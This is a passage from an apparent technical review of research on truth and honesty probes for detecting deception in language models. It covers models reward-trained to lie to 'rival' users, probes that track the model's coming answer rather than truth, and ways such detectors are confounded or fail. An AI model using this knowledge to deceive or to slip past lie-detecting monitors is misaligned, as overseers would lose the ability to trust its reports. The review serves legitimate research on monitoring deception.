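High probe accuracy under the deceptive instruction doesn't establish that the model still represents the truth. That instruction always calls for the opposite of the true answer, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign reversed. The probe could be accurate because the model represents the truth or because it already represents the false answer it will give. Training a probe under the honest instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one could distinguish these cases. Its predictions would still match the truth if it tracked truth, and would reverse if it tracked the answer.

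Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and averaged each feature over all the statements under each prompt. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts were almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.95). In Llama, the averages for the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from these between layers 10 and 16. At layer 16, the two features that differed most were active almost only under the honest prompt, while at layer 32 the pattern was reversed.

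This shows that the instruction changes the model's internal state, but not that the representation of truth has flipped. If the representations of true and false statements had only swapped, averages over equal numbers of both would have stayed the same. The shift could come from the words of the deceptive prompt or from the model's preparation to deceive, and Long and colleagues ran no interventions that might distinguish between these causes.

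A later intervention in the same setting suggests that the direction tracks the answer the model is about to give. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of features from Gemma-2-9B that aligned with a truth probe and strongly affected the output. Of 800 answers under the deceptive instruction, 86 changed from True to False and only four from False to True. If the features had recorded that a statement was true, and the model had then inverted that record to lie, removing them should have produced more True answers. The result makes more sense if the features were already pushing the model towards answering "True". However, the model answered correctly 40% of the time before the intervention, so it wasn't inverting consistently.

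### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to study this ambiguity between truth and answer. A system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The code changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter is coming. Each trial has four labels:

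| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: the bit that the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter: 0 if it comes first alphabetically, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer: the model's letter, decoded | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials. This is a natural choice for a developer who has never caught a model lying and so has no labelled lies. On every ally trial, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same number. The fitting algorithm therefore receives the same data whether the researcher intends to label the truth or the prescribed answer, and it returns the same probe.

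On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let *s₁* be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and *s₀* its score on one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for truth is

A_truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials where the bit is 0, so the comparison runs the other way:

A_answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)

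One of the scores must be higher or they must tie, so these probabilities cover every case and

A_truth + A_answer = 1

For example, suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairings of a bit-1 trial with a bit-0 trial, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed the identity across 751 combinations of model configuration and layer, but this only checks the code, because the identity always holds.

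A truth probe with an AUROC near 0 on rival trials therefore tracks the prescribed answer almost perfectly. This result does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth, because the AUROC would be about 0.5 if the activations contained no information about the bit.

### Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial

The remedy is to include examples where the labels disagree. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, rewarding true answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until it lied on every evaluated rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover truth from them.

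In four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, whereas one direction with opposite signs would give −1. In early layers the two directions were almost identical, and the ally-fitted probe usually ranked rival trials correctly. In one training run on Gemma, its AUROC on rival trials fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.000 by layer 29. The same fitting procedure can therefore give a direction that tracks truth in the middle layers and the model's answer near the end. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in models trained to make errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually recovered those models' latent knowledge, especially in middle layers.

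Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which property an ally-fitted probe will follow. Reward training led two other models to always report the same bit to rivals. The prescribed answer to rivals was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it would have had an AUROC for truth below 0.5. The ally-fitted probes instead had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The mixed probe was fitted on 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350, so the mixed probe's gain may come partly from having more data, as Jayabahu acknowledges. The experiment shows that the bit can be recovered, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if their model hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

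### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B in a version of the game without the letter code, using 15 wordings of the instruction on how to answer rivals. One wording served as the reference. For the other 14, probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on the reference wording and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

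With one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted score might have concluded that this wording had reversed the model's representation of truth. With another wording, under which the model lied almost exactly as often (80% of the time), the refitted probe scored 0.998.

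Freezing a probe isn't always safer than refitting it, because a frozen probe can't show whether a different direction would work on the new task. Jayabahu fitted a direction on prompts that stated the bit, then applied it to a task where the model had to work the bit out. The AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000.

### A copy of the prompt?

Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, like the note in the earlier example that Anna lives in Oslo. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation of the result, and addressed it with prompts that, instead of stating the bit, give the sizes of two queues and a rule for comparing them. For example, the bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q. On Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was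 readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't simply finding a copied token.

But this model was following an instruction to deceive, and in the run with recorded behaviour it lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to infer the bit and then lie only to rivals failed. So nobody has shown the near-zero score for a direction fitted on ally trials in a model that lies reliably and has to infer the truth itself.

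### Better at reading, worse at steering

Jayabahu steered along the mixed-fitted direction to see whether the model used it. In the Gemma model that lied to every rival, steering made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to lie, steering at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials where the bit was 1. Steering along the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16% and 93%, although that direction was much worse at ranking rival trials by truth.

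The model has to use some information about the bit to lie about it reliably, so these results don't show that it ignores the bit. They also don't prove that the ally-fitted direction represents the coming answer, because Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, which could favour the answer "1" whether or not it was true. Removing the mixed-fitted direction left behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the removal had not worked.

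### When the label is the instruction

Zou and colleagues' honesty direction came from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, where the fitting label is the instruction. Jayabahu calculates how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lies. If both instructions are equally common, and *d* is the model's rate of lying under each, the rate of agreement is

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

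Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so it followed the instructions at an average rate of 0.785. Gemma-2-9B always followed both instructions, a rate of 1, so the label for the instruction and the label for lying matched on every example. Perfect compliance makes examples easy to collect, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether the probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie.

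Inserting the replies, as Zou and colleagues did, removes lying from the data. Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the bit and so couldn't be lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials with new wordings. Jayabahu also tested whether a probe trained on the instructions could identify which of the model's own answers obeyed the instruction to lie. Only two wordings produced enough disobedience for this test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the probe had no consistent relation to lying.

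### A Tarski-style argument against truth probes

Better examples can separate truth from obedience or from the coming answer. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no examples could produce a perfect truth probe, linear or otherwise. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, by which a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. It can be set out as follows:

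1. A perfect truth probe outputs TRUE for every true sentence of the language and FALSE for every false one.
2. English can describe the probe and its outputs, so it contains the sentence D: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
3. D is true if and only if the probe outputs FALSE for D.
4. If the probe outputs TRUE for D, then D is false, by premise 3. If it outputs FALSE, then D is true. Either way, the probe is wrong about D.
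5. Therefore, no probe is a perfect truth probe for English.

The argument is valid, and its premises are plausible for a probe that must classify every sentence as true or false. One reply is to allow degrees of truth, so that the ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", could consistently score 0.5. Jansma answers with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". No score is right for this sentence, because any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1, and any score of 0.5 or above makes it false, so it should score 0.

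However, the argument shows only that the probe makes a mistake about one sentence, D. An actual probe will output something for D, and anyone who sees the output can tell whether D is true. The mistake doesn't imply anything about sentences that don't mention the probe, such as "Tokyo is in Japan". A researcher can exclude sentences about the probe's own scores and still require accuracy on all the others.

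Jansma's small demonstration fits this reading. A probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B, fitted on 120 sentences, was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its mistakes there were on arithmetic sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", and were unrelated to Tarski's theorem. Its scores for sentences like D were scattered, but it scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem. Jansma considers truth probes useful and notes that the undefinability of truth has not seriously hindered mathematics.

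The argument also doesn't apply to belief. Suppose a probe outputs TRUE exactly when the model believes a sentence, and consider "The belief probe outputs FALSE for this sentence". If the model doesn't believe the sentence, the probe correctly outputs FALSE, which makes the sentence true. The model then doesn't believe a true sentence, which is not a contradiction. Deriving one would require also assuming that the model always has correct beliefs about what the probe outputs.

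A perfect honesty probe avoids the paradox in the same way. Suppose a model asserts, "The honesty probe will score this statement as dishonest." If the model believes this, a perfect probe scores the statement as honest. The statement is then false, but an honest speaker can be mistaken. If the model doesn't believe it, a perfect probe scores it as dishonest, and the model has said something true while trying to deceive. Both cases are consistent. The paradox returns only if the model can see the score and adjusts its belief to match, because a score of "honest" would then make it disbelieve its own statement and a score of "dishonest" would make it sincere. Unless a model can see its own score, the argument gives no reason to think that a perfect honesty probe is impossible.

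## How the extraction method shapes the direction

Even when the examples separate honesty from the properties that usually accompany it, the choice of fitting method can greatly change the direction researchers extract from the same activations.

### Six fitting methods

In the table, each activation hᵢ has a label yᵢ, +1 for an honest response and −1 for a dishonest one. A probe's score is w · h + b, and its direction is w scaled to unit length. S is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how widely activations scatter around their class mean. For methods that use pairs, dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i.

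| Method | Formula or objective | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | w = μ₊ − μ₋ | a large gap between the averages, whatever the scatter around them |
| Linear discriminant analysis | w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | a large gap relative to the scatter |
| Logistic regression | minimize Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) | confident and correct classification, especially of borderline examples |
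| Principal component of paired differences | maximize Σ (w · dᵢ)², with w of length one | large differences within pairs, whichever way they point |
| Least squares | minimize Σ (w · hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² | scores close to +1 and −1 |
| Ridge regression | minimize the least-squares sum plus λ‖w‖² | scores close to +1 and −1, from small weights |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the two class averages, whereas logistic regression takes every training activation into account. If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so a few examples near the boundary can determine the direction.

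Zou and colleagues' reading vectors are principal components of paired differences, and such a component can be unrelated to the honesty label. Suppose the differences have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in one entry, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 9 in another. The average squared difference is 2² + 1 = 5 in the first entry and 9 in the second. The principal component therefore lies along the second entry, although that entry doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest responses on average.

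### Two directions 83 degrees apart

Suppose the honest mean exceeds the dishonest one by 2 in the first entry and by 0.2 in the second. Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.01. The difference of means is (2, 0.2). Linear discriminant analysis divides each gap by its variance, which gives (2/4, 0.2/0.01) = (0.5, 20). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

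(2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20) / (2.01 × 20.01) ≈ 0.124

so they are about 83 degrees apart.

Both directions separate the classes, but the discriminant direction does so better. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.94 along the discriminant direction and 0.76 along the difference of means. The gap between the classes is smaller in the second entry than in the first, but it is twice that entry's standard deviation, while the gap in the first entry is only one standard deviation.

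Steering can reverse the ranking. A fair comparison scales each direction so that adding it gives the average dishonest response the same probe score as the average honest one. At that scale, the difference of means adds (2, 0.2), and the discriminant direction adds about (0.006, 0.25). If the later layers use only the first entry, the discriminant direction has almost no effect, because it closes just 0.3% of the gap between the honest and dishonest averages in that entry. If they use only the second, both directions work.

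The activations alone therefore don't show which of the two, if either, is "the" honesty direction. That depends on what the later layers read. Successful steering with the difference of means isn't enough to identify it either, because a large part of that direction may have no effect, as in the earlier example of the idle entry.

A good direction for reading a variable can also differ from the direction along which the model stores it. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector holds honesty plus the length of the reply, and the second holds length alone. The best way to read honesty is to subtract the second entry from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1), but a change in honesty moves only the first entry. Haufe and colleagues similarly warned neuroimaging researchers in 2014 that a decoder can put a heavy weight on a channel that carries no signal. Marks and Tegmark prefer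 the difference of means for this reason. Features that vary independently of the label cancel out in the averages, while logistic regression tilts its direction to compensate for them. But if honest replies in the data tend to be longer, the difference of means includes length too.

### Comparisons on language models

Marks and Tegmark got steering effects of 0.85 and 0.97 in a 13-billion-parameter model using a difference of means. Logistic regression fitted to the same statements gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. The methods were closer in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference of means gave 0.81 and 0.95 and logistic regression gave 0.61 and 1.00.

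One of their controls complicates the case for the difference of means. They fitted directions to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels. These directions detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet the difference-of-means version had steering effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the test statements, which may explain the steering effects. Because of that correlation, a strong effect on those statements is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

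Other comparisons found no method that was consistently best. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 study of directions for how pleasant a described situation is, logistic regression classified best, with about 83% accuracy, but steered worse than most other methods in later layers. Even random directions classified with about 60% accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested logistic regression and the difference of means in one pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the difference of means detected better and logistic regression steered better, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data.

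How much the methods disagree also varies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to fit an honesty direction to replies in which a model admitted or concealed a past failure. This direction pointed almost the same way as the difference of means at every layer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found far less agreement between methods when predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer's instruction or a conflicting one from the user. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between the difference of means and the discriminant direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between logistic regression and the discriminant direction. At its best layer, each of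 the three predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.81.

In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering tests, the discriminant direction separated the outcomes best but raised the rate at which the model followed the developer only from 0.132 to 0.156. An average of four logistic regression directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. The experiment tested obedience to one side rather than honesty, but it shows that a direction's accuracy can reveal little about its effect on the model's behavior.

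### Fitting noise

Some disagreement between methods comes from noise. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe for it has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry plus a constant. If 4,097 activations are labelled by coin toss, requiring the probe's score for each activation to equal its label gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. These have a solution whenever the points are in general position, with no coincidences such as three points on one line. A probe can therefore separate the activations perfectly under any labelling.

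Honesty datasets are often much smaller than this. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data has 306 facts, each under an honest and a deceptive prompt, and Herbster and colleagues fitted their honesty direction to 50 scenarios. With so few examples, perfect separation of the training data is very weak evidence. Herbster and colleagues' plot of the first two principal components is better evidence. The honest and dishonest replies form separate clusters in it, and principal components are computed without the labels, so the clusters can't come from fitting labels to noise.

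Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has fitted noise, but not one that has memorized something that recurs in the test data.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The tags have no linguistic basis, and a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

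selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have memorized much more of it. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real task barely changed.

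*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to the design of this one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it very different from the task it is supposed to calibrate.

A similar control for honesty would give each scenario a random label, keep that label through every rewording, and test the probe on new rewordings. A high score would show that the probe can succeed by recognizing scenarios. Many researchers use a simpler control that randomizes every label independently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes this version and says that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property.

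A probe can have high selectivity without detecting honesty. If lying is perfectly aliased with the instruction to lie, a probe that detects only the instruction can be 100% accurate on new examples of the same kind. With random labels it would be about 50% accurate, so its selectivity would be 50 points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results show why other baselines matter. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, but a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the styles of wording reached 0.80 without any activations. Comparing the best probe's 0.97 with 0.50 instead of 0.80 therefore exaggerates its improvement.

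A control can also test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when an experimenter patches them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position can't explain.

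For honesty, the equivalent control would shuffle labels only among replies to the same instruction. If the model always obeyed, all replies to a given instruction would have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing. The control probe would then match the real one, and the resulting selectivity of zero would show that the honesty labels were perfectly confounded with the instructions.

### Searching for truth without labels

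Most of these methods need labels, which researchers don't have for questions that nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels, relying only on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activation for each, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, which removes the difference between the two words. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The method fits the probe by minimizing the average of

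[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second requires one of them to be near 0, since otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5.

In early tests across five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues showed the model UnifiedQA a series of wrongly answered questions, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so for these evaluations they chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

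*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) then proved that the objective isn't specific to truth. Let *h* be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and consider the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of its loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − h is 0. The loss can't be lower than zero, so the probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is *h*.

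A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any feature, replacing each probability *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where the probe's answer differs from the feature produces a new probe whose answers match the feature on every question. With a slightly corrected version of the confidence term, the new probe has the same loss as the original.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. If *h* is unrelated to the answer, the probe must score "Yes" texts above "No" texts when *h* is 1 and below them when *h* is 0. No weighted sum of *h* and whether the text says "Yes" or "No" can do this, just as no weighted sum of belief and answer can represent honesty. A linear probe can therefore work only if the activations already combine the two properties.

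Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can happen. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla to classify film reviews. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy, but others trained on the same data from different random starting points did not.

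In a more realistic version, each prompt included a statement that "Alice" considered the review positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and so gave wrong answers only to questions about companies. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then predicted her answers about companies, even though the final question didn't state them. For a model trained to follow instructions, the prompts had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a clear effect.

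These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the film-review experiment could just detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match. They also found that Contrast-Consistent Search agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Principal component analysis does not use consistency, so the consistency requirement probably contributed little to the original results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the approach, points out its hidden assumption that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent difference left is knowledge.

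Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments. Zou and colleagues' method is more likely to have the problem because it also picks the most prominent difference within pairs, which may be the role the model is told to play.

### Why least squares favours quiet directions

A probe trained on labeled data may find a direction that the model doesn't use. In an early test, Fabien of SaferAI looked for the direction that GPT-J uses to choose between words such as "her" and "his". Ordinary probes failed to find it, but optimizing a direction on the effects of interventions worked much better. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the optimized direction, which did worse on more varied text.

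Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain mathematically how a least-squares probe can go wrong. Rotate the activations to their principal components, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each component. If *z* is the coordinate along one component and *f* is the property to predict, both with their averages subtracted, the probe minimizes

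Σ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

over the weight *w*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ zⱼfⱼ / (Σ zⱼ² + λ) = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where *n* is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of *z*. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

Components unrelated to the property cause the trouble. In a finite sample, their covariance with the property is rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the property. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, and the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

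Suppose there are 8,000 examples and σ_f is 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the property, so its covariance with the property is 1. A second component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a covariance of about 0.00011 that is due only to chance. Least squares gives the first component a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.19 and 0.00009.

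Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", using people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes for birth year to the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. Then they replaced one person's value along each probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to the second person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which fits a direction directly to the outcomes of such swaps. The intervention loss is the average squared distance, in decades, between the model's prediction and the second person's decade. The prediction error is scaled so that always guessing the average year scores 1.

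| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Fitted to interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. The ridge direction roughly halved the loss. Even the direction fitted to interventions left a typical error of about 2.5 decades, so none of the three fully controlled the answer.

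Emneby and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Ridge regression largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so it wasn't just picking the highest-variance direction. They also searched the span of the 100 components that least squares weighted most heavily, in case some combination of them affected the output, and found no direction that did.

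Testing on new names would have helped reveal the problem in this case. With a fifth of the data held out, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But held-out accuracy isn't always enough. A second experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, where the correct response to each intervention is known exactly. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe's error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet steering along its direction had almost no effect. The quiet directions carried information about the hidden states that generalized to new data, but the network didn't use it.

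Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss, and larger penalties made the language-model results worse again. A researcher who chose the penalty by prediction error alone might not get the same direction. The mathematics shows why least squares is prone to fail, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression succeeds.

### From birth years to honesty

Applying these results to honesty is an inference, because Emneby and colleagues tested one numerical property in one language model. Their theory covers regression on continuous quantities, while most honesty probes use logistic regression on two classes.

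There is a mathematical reason to expect some carry-over. When the labels are +1 and −1, least squares without a penalty gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. As the ridge penalty grows, the direction turns towards the difference of means. In the two-entry example above, the angle between the ridge direction and the difference of means changes as follows:

| Penalty, λ/n | Angle to the difference of means |
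|---|---|
| 0 | 83° |
| 0.1 | 69° |
| 1 | 21° |
| 10 | 2° |

The two methods are therefore the ends of one scale, and the strength of the penalty determines where the result falls between them. Logistic regression with a heavy penalty also approaches the difference of means when the classes are equally large, which could explain why these two methods' directions sometimes nearly agree. Scaling the data also affects the direction. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, standardize every entry to the same variance before fitting logistic regression, which removes the penalty's bias against low-variance entries.

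The closest evidence on honesty comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who fitted logistic regression probes for truth to Gemma-2-9B's activations under an instruction to deceive. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried, but the features the probes relied on changed with the penalty. Of the 30 sparse autoencoder features with the most weight in the unpenalized probe, about 23 were still in the top 30 under a light penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. They left these probes out of their main experiments because the features a probe relies on depend on an arbitrary setting. They didn't test which penalized direction most affected the model's answers, so it is unknown whether an intermediate penalty works best for truth, as it did for birth year.

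## One honesty direction or many

Honesty directions often fail on topics, layers or prompts other than the ones they were fitted on. One might expect a direction to work in these other settings if it represented a variable that the model uses in general. Researchers disagree about whether the failures are evidence against such a variable or only against the direction they fitted. Most of the evidence concerns truth directions, because true and false statements are easier to collect than lies.

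### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, or probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes also worked on topics left out of their training, which suggested that they had found a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and found that they did badly on negated sentences, even after some training on them. Without that training, probes that were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts were only 37 to 41% accurate on the negated versions, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

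Accuracy below 50% means the probes tended to get negated sentences backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. Contrast-Consistent Search did no better. Its last-layer probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", giving affirmative sentences an average probability of being true of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group was true.

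Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth vector and t_P is a vector whose sign depends on negation. True and false affirmative statements then differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated statements by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe fitted only to affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. The gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

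(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer. It can fail completely on negated statements even though t_G separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements.

In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G classified affirmative and negated statements well on topics left out of the fitting. Adding statements with "and" and "or" revealed no third large component. But after they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the activations also contained topic-specific information about truth. Their detector, which uses t_G, correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

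Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, have since found limits to this seemingly strong evidence for a general direction. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

### Layers, tasks and prompts

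Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other sentences of that form. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

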